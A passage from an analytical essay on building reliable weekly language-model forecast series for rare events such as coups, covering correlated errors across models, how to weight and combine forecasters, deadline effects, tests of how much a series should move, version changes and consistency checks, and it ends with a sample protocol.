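The last row probably exaggerates the effect, because a model that is nearly guessing makes scattered errors. The two Tulu rows are better evidence that preference training makes copies of a model err together more often. The training may teach the model to concentrate on the kind of answer people prefer, so separate copies give the same answer more often.

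Preference training also raised accuracy, so the higher error correlation does not make it bad for forecasting. Suppose a very large crowd of copies votes, and the share of votes for the right answer is its forecast. If each copy is wrong a fraction m of the time and r is the correlation between copies' errors, the crowd's expected Brier score is m² + r × m(1 − m). For the larger Tulu model, this is about 0.20 before preference training and 0.18 after it. Voting improves on a single copy by less after training, but the crowd is still more accurate than it was before.

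The experiment differs from forecasting coups in that the models were small, could not search, and chose between two answers about settled facts. TruthfulQA also collects common mistakes, which models may have picked up from the same text, so it probably produces more shared errors than ordinary questions would. The ranking of the options is more likely to carry over to forecasting than the exact figures are. Four models of different origins (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM) had a correlation of 0.40 with one another, so ten forecasters drawn from them would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, compared with 1.4 for ten copies of one model.

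### Large teams and weak members

In FutureEval's summer 2026 results, a team combining all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the ten best. Wilson reports that every team of thirty or more did worse than the team of ten. In spring, a team of four had the best estimated score, and the decline after ten levelled off at around fifty.

Correlation alone cannot explain the decline. In the formula above, adding a forecaster of equal skill never makes the average worse, however closely its errors match the others'. The team of 274 did worse because most of its members were weaker than the top ten. A few bad bots hardly affect a median, but the ten best in a team of 274 hardly affect it either.

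Weakness alone cannot explain the team's score of −12.08 either, which means that the team typically gave the actual outcome about 89% as much probability as the professionals did. If a bot is typically 20 points off and 264 such bots have independent errors that average zero, their mean should be only about one point off. The weak bots' errors therefore did not cancel out and must have had much in common. In spring, more than a third of the bots were Metaculus's own, which all used the same prompt. Among the leading bots, nine of the ten best-placed makers who answered Metaculus's survey used GPT-5.4 for their final forecasts.

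The two explanations work together, as a group of two forecasters shows. Suppose that one typically errs by σ₁ = 10 points and the other by σ₂ = 20. The average is most accurate if the weaker one gets a weight of

(σ₁² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

If one forecaster has a typical error of 10 points, another has 20, and their errors are independent, the best weighted average gives the weaker forecaster 20% of the weight and has a typical error of 8.9 points. Equal weights would raise that error to 11.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the weaker forecaster should get no weight. TimeSeek reports a similar case, in which Intellect-3's errors were the least like the market's, but it was one of the least accurate models. The best two-model averages all included Claude, the most accurate model.

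### Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy

Agreement among models naturally makes an analyst more confident in their forecast. Suppose ten models' estimates of a coup probability average 6%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models' errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of 2/√10, or about 0.6 points, and the analyst could report a range of roughly 5% to 7%.

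The spread between models reflects only the errors they do not share. If each model's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two models have correlation r, the expected variance between forecasts is (1 − r)σ². For ten models with r = 0.5, a variance of 4 between forecasts implies that σ² is 8, and the average forecast has an error variance of 8 × (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 4.4. Its standard error is therefore 2.1 points, more than three times the 0.63 points that independent errors would imply. As r approaches 1, the forecasts become identical, but their errors do not shrink. An error band based on disagreement between models would therefore usually be too narrow, and narrowest where their errors are most correlated.

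Agreement can also justify a more extreme forecast, but only if the forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two models start at 50%, each finds a separate piece of evidence, and each moves to 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. Someone with both pieces should multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. If both models read the same article, the right answer is still 80%. Many systems correct language models for excessive caution by making their forecasts more extreme. This is therefore riskier when the correction was set on a group of models with varied evidence but the analyst's models all use one search service.

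Another danger appears when many people use the same model. If twenty embassies each rely on their own analyst, and each analyst has an independent 10% chance of missing the signs of a coup, then on average two embassies will be caught unprepared and the other eighteen can warn them. If all twenty instead use one model with the same 10% chance, the average is still two, but it comes from a 10% chance that all twenty are unprepared and a 90% chance that none are. Traders who use that model would also push market prices towards its forecast, so prices would no longer be an independent check on the model.

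### A shared blind spot: the pace of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress show that people and models can err in the same direction. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Alexander's example is the 5% chance they gave in summer 2026 that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year.

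One such forecast proves little, because one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen. The case depends on repeated errors in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, slightly.

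*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one expert's error in forecasting the time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long a human expert would take) that the best model completes about half the time. In January, the time horizon was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, so more than half the doublings forecast for the year had happened in under two months. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

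Unlike the forecasts that underestimated progress, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, overestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. Some of the experts Alexander consulted also doubt that there is a problem.

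Language models may underestimate AI progress partly because they were trained on text by people who underestimated it, and partly because that text ends before the newest systems appear. Standard forecasting advice may add to this error. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for most questions, but when something is changing fast, every bot with this prompt will err in the same direction.

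Raising every technology forecast would be a mistake, because the direction of a shared error may differ from one technology question to another. In Spiro's data, both the models and the Metaculus crowd gave technology events too much probability, by 25 points on average for questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release. That average comes from only 16 questions.

### Making the forecasters differ

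Giving the models different evidence is the most promising of the easy remedies. The test on stored results showed that search services return mostly different pages, so models using different services would read quite different material. Metaculus found no search service clearly better than the others, which suggests that using several need not reduce accuracy much. Its spring winner, GreeneiBot2, drew on AskNews, two Perplexity services and GPT-5's own search, though Metaculus does not claim that this is why it won. For a coup series, one model might read the local-language press, another economic data and a third the armed forces' statements. However, each model would then see only part of the evidence, and a plain average of their forecasts will be too cautious when the separate parts point the same way.

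Giving copies of a model different instructions can also reduce the correlation between their errors. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy, and the effective number of independent copies rose from 1.6 to 2.05. Making some copies' answers more random lowered the correlation about as much, but accuracy fell by 4.4 points.

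Weighting models by their past accuracy reduces the influence of weak ones. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) have each model submit a forecast and a wager, and use the wagers as weights. A model that wagers w and expects to outscore the others by A has an expected payoff of wA − cw², where c is a constant that discourages large wagers. Its best wager is A/(2c), so doubling A doubles the wager, and a model that expects to do worse than the others wagers nothing. These weights matched the accuracy of centrally trained ones on several question-answering tests and one forecasting benchmark.

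The models have to learn how much to wager from resolved questions, and an analyst who follows coups has few of those. Allowing for correlation as well as accuracy requires even more data, since ten models have 45 pairwise correlations to estimate. A simple average of a few strong systems is therefore a better choice for most monitoring. In FutureEval's spring results, teams of two to ten scored about the same, which suggests that the exact number matters little.

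Adding a person to a group of models may improve the forecast more than adding any number of models. If ten equally skilled models have errors with a correlation of 0.6, they are worth 1.6 independent forecasters, and unlimited further models of the same kind would raise that only to 1.7. Adding to the ten one country expert who is no more accurate than a single model, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the models', would raise the effective number to 2.1 if the expert received about 35% of the weight. A market price can help in the same way, since its errors in TimeSeek differed considerably from the models'.

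The 0.2 is an assumption, and the example of AI progress shows that it can be too optimistic. Spiro compared the average errors of the three models and the Metaculus crowd in five subject areas. For questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the models' errors and the crowd's had a correlation of 0.87 across subjects, perhaps because the models had learned people's habits of thought from human writing. For later questions the correlation was −0.28. With only five subjects, either correlation could be due to chance.

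Human forecasters may also start to copy the models. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the eventual outcomes, and after allowing for that Spiro found no significant effect of the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and it covers the first months of ChatGPT, when far fewer people used such systems. An analyst who wants a country expert's independent judgement should therefore ask for a probability before showing the expert the models' forecasts.

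## Turning separate forecasts into a usable series

Averaging three models' forecasts with a country expert's may give an analyst the best available probability of a coup on a given Monday, but a chart of a year of these weekly averages can still be misleading. The line may fall only because the question's deadline is approaching, jump because the models gave different answers when asked the same question again, or shift because a developer replaced a model. It may also contradict the analyst's forecasts for related events.

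### Deadlines

If the risk of a coup is a steady 0.2% a day, the chance of one within 180 days is 1 − 0.998^180, or about 30%, and the chance within 30 days is about 6%. A series for a coup "by 30 June" would fall from 30% at the start of January to 6% at the end of May, although the daily risk had not changed. A series for a coup "this year" would start at 52% on 1 January, fall to 6% by the start of December, and return to 52% when the next year's question replaced it.

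The decline can also hide a real increase in danger. In the table below, the daily risk doubles between the second and third rows, but the probability of a coup by the deadline stays the same.

| Days to deadline | Daily risk | Coup by the deadline | Coup within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.2% | 30% | 16% |
| 120 | 0.2% | 21% | 16% |
| 60 | 0.4% | 21% | 30% |
| 30 | 0.4% | 11% | 30% |

The last column shows a constant-horizon probability, the chance that the event happens within a fixed number of days from the date of the forecast. It rises when the danger rises and stays level otherwise.

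A forecast P with d days left can be converted to a horizon of h days by assuming the same risk every day:

P(h) = 1 − (1 − P)^(h/d).

The conversion works well if h is shorter than d, but close to the deadline it magnifies small errors. With 10 days left, forecasts of 2% and 3% convert to 90-day probabilities of 17% and 24%. The conversion is mainly useful for market prices, such as those in the deadline ladders that Fan and colleagues studied, because a language model can forecast the next 90 days directly.

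A constant-horizon probability can change without any news. If a country has an election in June, the election enters the 90-day window in March, and the probability may rise that week. Publishing 30-day and 365-day probabilities as well helps readers recognise this. The model should forecast each horizon separately. WorldMonitor, a website that publishes automated forecasts of world events, instead projects its forecasts to 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days using preset curves for each subject, so readers can learn little from the differences between horizons about when a particular event will happen.

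### How much a series should move

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a way to test whether forecasts move too much without knowing the correct probabilities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty at probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero once the outcome is known. If a forecaster responds rationally to news, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

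The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step from p to p′,

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

A rational forecaster's next probability equals the current one on average, so the average change is zero. Someone who expects to say 40% next week should say 40% now. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

Augenblick and Rabin give the example of two coin tosses and the probability that both land heads, which starts at 25%. Half the time, the first coin lands tails, so the probability drops to zero and movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. Otherwise, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The average is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

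A coup forecast that starts at 30% should therefore have an expected movement of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 by the time the question settles, counting the final step to 0% or 100%. Suppose each daily forecast also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Every daily change then contains two errors, today's and yesterday's, which add 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018 to the expected movement. Over 100 days they add 0.18, so the expected movement is nearly twice what it would be without the errors.

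Less careful systems would do worse. The small open model's forecasts differed by six points on average between identical runs, which implies a random error of about 5 points per forecast. Over a year of weekly forecasts, that error would add about 0.29 to the sum of squared weekly changes.

Because a model can forecast the same question many times in one day, an analyst can measure this error and subtract its effect. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for noise in this way when it applies the test to language model agents. Augenblick and Rabin are less inclined to excuse noise, since a person whose genuine beliefs fluctuate at random is not updating rationally. Their stricter view is better for a reader of a coup series, because random movements look the same as warnings.

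Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only when total movement across all the series is at least 3, which takes about 15 settled questions that started at 30%, or about 150 that started at 2%. The test also applies only to events with a fixed deadline. A constant-horizon series covers a slightly different period each week, so its next value need not equal its current one on average. An analyst who publishes 90-day probabilities should therefore also forecast a fixed-deadline version of the question for testing.

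A series can pass the test without being informative. A forecaster who ignores all news and answers 30% until the question settles has an expected movement of exactly 0.21. Random errors add movement and slow reactions reduce it, so these two faults can also cancel out.

Smoothing a noisy series can make it slow to react. Suppose each new value is the average of last week's value and the latest forecast, and the true risk jumps from 10% to 50%. The series will show 30%, 40% and 45% over the next three weeks. Total movement, the sum of squared changes, is 0.053, compared with 0.16 for an immediate jump, and anyone who knows the method can predict the next change. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) analyses forecasters who compromise with their previous forecast in this way, and shows that the resulting miscalibration can be detected from the sequence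 of forecasts. Averaging several runs made on the same day reduces noise without this delay.

People also struggle with this test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Reporting errors could explain this only if they were implausibly large. Sports prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. A good market price is therefore a demanding standard for a model series.

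### How models revise their forecasts

Repeated model forecasts can react too little to news or too much, depending largely on whether the model sees its earlier forecasts.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compared models' revisions with those of the Metaculus crowd. Its test, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs, each matching a question with a news item. Each model forecast a question as of the day it was posted, then again as of a later date with the news item in the prompt. The best model's forecast moved in the same direction as the crowd's (up, down or unchanged) in 35% of cases. When asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time.

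Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' revisions are much too small. This may be partly because the models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which cannot express a change of two or three points. The models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A more useful finding is that the two larger reasoning models agreed with the crowd less, by about three points, when they were given the full sequence of news instead of only the latest item. They often raised their forecasts when the crowd's forecast had not moved.

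Stronger models can also stick too closely to their first answers. In *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), agents worked through a simulated three months, from late December 2025 to March 2026, searching an archive that gained new articles each day. They answered 330 questions and could revise their answers at any time. GPT-5.5, the best agent, answered 24.8% of the questions correctly. When the researchers asked it each question afresh, one day before the answer became known, it was right 31.2% of the time. Some of that gain may come from concentrating on one question at a time, but the agents also recovered poorly from bad starting forecasts. When every agent began with the weakest one's forecasts, none had caught up by the end with a forecaster who made no predictions.

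In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents submitted forecasts on the first day, then skipped through the calendar and hardly revised them until the researchers prompted them to update. A monitoring system should therefore require a new forecast on every scheduled date.

Removing the model's memory creates the opposite problem, forecasts that change too much. In tests by Tao and colleagues, forecasts made without memory changed 1.24 times as much between dates as the market price did, compared with 0.76 times for forecasts made with memory. When the model was given all the evidence collected so far, but not its earlier forecasts, the ratio was 0.91, though only 49% of those changes were in the same direction as the market's. Goel and colleagues also found that agents without memory sometimes overreacted when a search returned weak or old evidence.

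The most promising compromise is to give the model all the earlier evidence but not its earlier probabilities, and to average several fresh runs. Tao and colleagues made only one forecast per date in each setup, so their results cannot show whether averaging would fix the poor match in direction.

A model can also entrench its first impression within a single forecast. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a separate model rate the probability implied at the start and end of a model's reasoning, then measured how well the starting probability predicted the change. If the slope of that relationship is 0.2 and no change is expected at 50%, a starting view of 80% rises to 86% on average and one of 20% falls to 14%, whatever the evidence. They found this kind of entrenchment across all the kinds of models and prompts they tested, and models that showed more of it tended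 to have worse Brier scores. Opening each weekly prompt with last week's forecast could encourage it.

Slow reactions matter most just before an event. In Yang and colleagues' Prophet Arena benchmark, models forecast the same event at several scheduled times. As resolution approached, they absorbed new information more slowly than markets did.

### When the system changes

A company can keep using the same survey question for decades, but few language models remain available that long. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, could not test the forecasting system that Halawi and colleagues had described a year earlier, because the services it relied on had been discontinued. A developer may also update a model without changing its name, and a search company can change how it ranks results without telling anyone. Any of these changes could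 shift the forecasts in a way that looks like a response to news.

Running the old and new versions side by side for several weeks gives an estimate of the size of the break. Suppose the old version's forecasts of a coup in one country average 8% over eight weeks and the new version's average 12%. If each weekly value has an independent error of 3 points, the estimated gap of 4 points has a standard error of 1.5 points. The true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points, so eight weeks for one country are not enough to measure it well. Running both versions on fifty countries would give a much better estimate if the gap is similar across them.

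The analyst can then link the two parts of the series by shifting the new forecasts. For probabilities near zero, it is better to subtract the gap in log-odds than in percentage points, so that no value becomes negative. Here the gap is 0.45 in log-odds, so a later forecast of 20% from the new version becomes 14% on the old version's scale.

Linking preserves the old version's errors. If the true risk was 12% all along, the new version was right and the adjusted series will remain too low. The analyst should therefore publish the raw forecasts from both versions, mark the date of the change, and offer the linked series separately for readers who care mainly about changes.

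A frozen version of the forecaster avoids breaks in the series while it is in use. This requires an open-weight model, which the analyst can download and keep, along with fixed prompts, code and settings. The frozen model's forecasts will get worse as its knowledge ages, but it is a useful control. If the main system's forecast jumps after an upgrade and the frozen model's forecast on the same evidence does not, the upgrade is the likely cause.

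Stored evidence allows a new model version to be run on past weeks immediately, without waiting for an overlap, provided its training ended before those weeks. WorldMonitor keeps using older models to extract warning signals from the news until it has settled how a change would affect the calibration of its forecasts.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

An analyst who follows several related events can check the forecasts against each other for consistency before any of the events resolves. A successful coup cannot be more likely than a coup attempt, and a coup within 90 days cannot be more likely than one within a year.

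Paleka and colleagues turned ten such rules into a test. They asked forecasters about logically related questions separately, then calculated how much a trader could be certain of winning by betting against the answers. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

This is zero when p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues use for a failure.

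That threshold is too lenient for rare events. If a model gives 2% to a coup and 95% to no coup, the profit is only 0.007, so the pair passes. Yet the second answer implies a 5% chance of a coup, more than twice the first. A series of coup forecasts needs a stricter limit, perhaps a maximum ratio between the two implied probabilities.

On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, forecasters with fewer consistency violations had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.85 on one measure. On questions generated from news articles, the correlation was 0.49 on a different measure. Some checks tracked accuracy especially closely, including one on conditional probabilities with a correlation above 0.9. These figures come from a small number of forecasters, many built on the same models. They compare forecasters, not individual forecasts, so they don't show that a consistent forecast for one country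 is more accurate than an inconsistent one.

Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts until related answers agreed. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not on other rules, and they were no more accurate. An analyst should therefore use contradictions between forecasts to find badly worded questions or unstable forecasts, and keep the original numbers on record even if the published ones are adjusted.

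### Series that already exist

WorldMonitor is one of the few public projects that come close to a model-based replacement for a market price. It publishes each forecast with the rule that will settle it, and if it corrects the rule while the forecast is pending, it keeps the original. It marks each outcome as yes, no or void, meaning nobody could settle the question fairly, and publishes the share of voids. That share matters because a publisher could improve its score by voiding awkward questions.

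WorldMonitor's record is too short to judge. In October 2026 it put that record under audit and withdrew its scores until it has at least 30 groups of related forecasts, including five that came true and five that did not. The scores will then cover a moving window of recent forecasts instead of the whole history. WorldMonitor blends its forecast with a market price where it can find a matching contract. For events without a contract, where an analyst most needs a substitute, its estimates come from its own signal rules. Each forecast's data show whether it includes a market price.

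The research benchmarks have better records, but their questions are poorly suited to monitoring. ForecastBench's software collects new questions and resolutions every night, and Metaculus continuously ranks the major models on most of its open questions. Both measure how well models forecast in general, and neither is designed to provide an unbroken series for the events a ministry cares about. Prophet Arena is closer to such a series because it repeats its forecasts and logs every probability with the model's explanation, but it draws its events from active prediction markets and shows models the prices. The companies FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen offer forecasts on questions that no market covers. Bright Line Watch's collection shows that outsiders can publish such forecasts with dates and reasoning.

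Researchers who need a long history may prefer an index to a probability series. The *AI-GPR Index* measures daily geopolitical risk from 1960 to March 2026, using a language model to score articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Chicago Tribune*. The index can show that tension was unusually high in a given week, but a value twice as high doesn't mean that war was twice as likely. Its scores for old articles could also reflect hindsight, since the model was trained on text that describes how events such as the Cuban missile crisis ended.

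### A protocol for one coup series

Take a country with no coup contract on any exchange and little coverage in English. The analyst wants a weekly 90-day probability, starting on Monday 7 December 2026. The main question could read:

> Between 00:00 UTC on the issue date and 23:59 UTC ninety days later, will soldiers or security forces remove the president from office by force or threat of force, and keep the president out for at least seven days?

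The rules should say that two of three named news agencies must report the removal. The removal must begin within the window, though the seven days may run past the window's end. A failed attempt counts as no. A resignation counts as yes only if the agencies report that soldiers forced it.

The system also answers four companion questions. Two cover the next 30 and 365 days. The third covers any coup attempt in the next 90 days, successful or not, and its probability must be at least as high as the main forecast. The fourth covers a successful coup by 31 December 2027, and its fixed deadline is necessary for the movement test.

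The system runs at the same hour every Monday. If a run fails, the analyst leaves that week blank and does not fill it in later, following Tao and colleagues' rule for missed collections. Extra forecasts after dramatic news are useful, but the analyst should label them and leave them out of the weekly series, because including them would overrepresent frightening weeks.

A trial run can determine how many forecasts to average. Suppose the probability is about 3% and single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Expected movement to settlement is 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029. Over 52 weeks, noise from single runs would add 0.023, increasing movement by 80%. Averaging ten runs would reduce that increase to 8%. Each run should do its own searches, or the spread between runs will miss the variation in what the search service returns. Most of the runs can use the main system,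 with one frozen open-weight model as a separate control.

With ten runs, each published value has a random error of about 0.5 percentage points, and the difference between two weeks has an error of about 0.7 points. A rise from 2.4% to 3.1% is therefore no evidence of new danger. If the rise is larger, the analyst can rerun this week's system on last week's stored evidence. If the rerun gives a probability as high as this week's, something other than the new articles caused the change.

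For every run, the analyst stores the search queries and full results, the prompt, the model's exact version, its answer and its explanation. The forecast should be public before anyone can know the outcome. If the subject is too sensitive for that, the analyst can publish a cryptographic hash instead, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered a single character. Releasing the file later proves that the forecast existed when the analyst published the hash. Corrections go in a new entry beside the original.

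An analyst can't score this series by itself, because the country may not have a coup for decades. The same system should therefore forecast the same question for perhaps sixty countries. That produces 3,120 weekly forecasts a year, but consecutive forecasts cover nearly the same three months, so there are only about 240 separate country-quarters. If 1% of them include a coup, the analyst will see two or three coups a year. Reaching even WorldMonitor's minimum of five events would take about two years, and showing that the system beats the historical rate would take far longer, so the early evidence has to come from more frequent events. The analyst should set the scoring rules before the first forecast and publish the system's scores alongside those of a forecaster who always gives the historical rate.

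Every value also needs a label showing how it was made. The figures below are invented.

| Forecast date | 90-day probability | System version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2026 | 2.6% | A | back-filled on 7 December |
| 7 December 2026 | 2.4% | A | live |
| 14 December 2026 | none | A | missed |
| 5 April 2027 | 3.1% | A | live, last week of overlap |
| 5 April 2027 | 4.4% | B | live, last week of overlap |

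A chart should show back-filled values in a different colour from live ones, with no line joining the two. The data file should also have a column that labels each value as back-filled or live, because people will copy the numbers without the chart.
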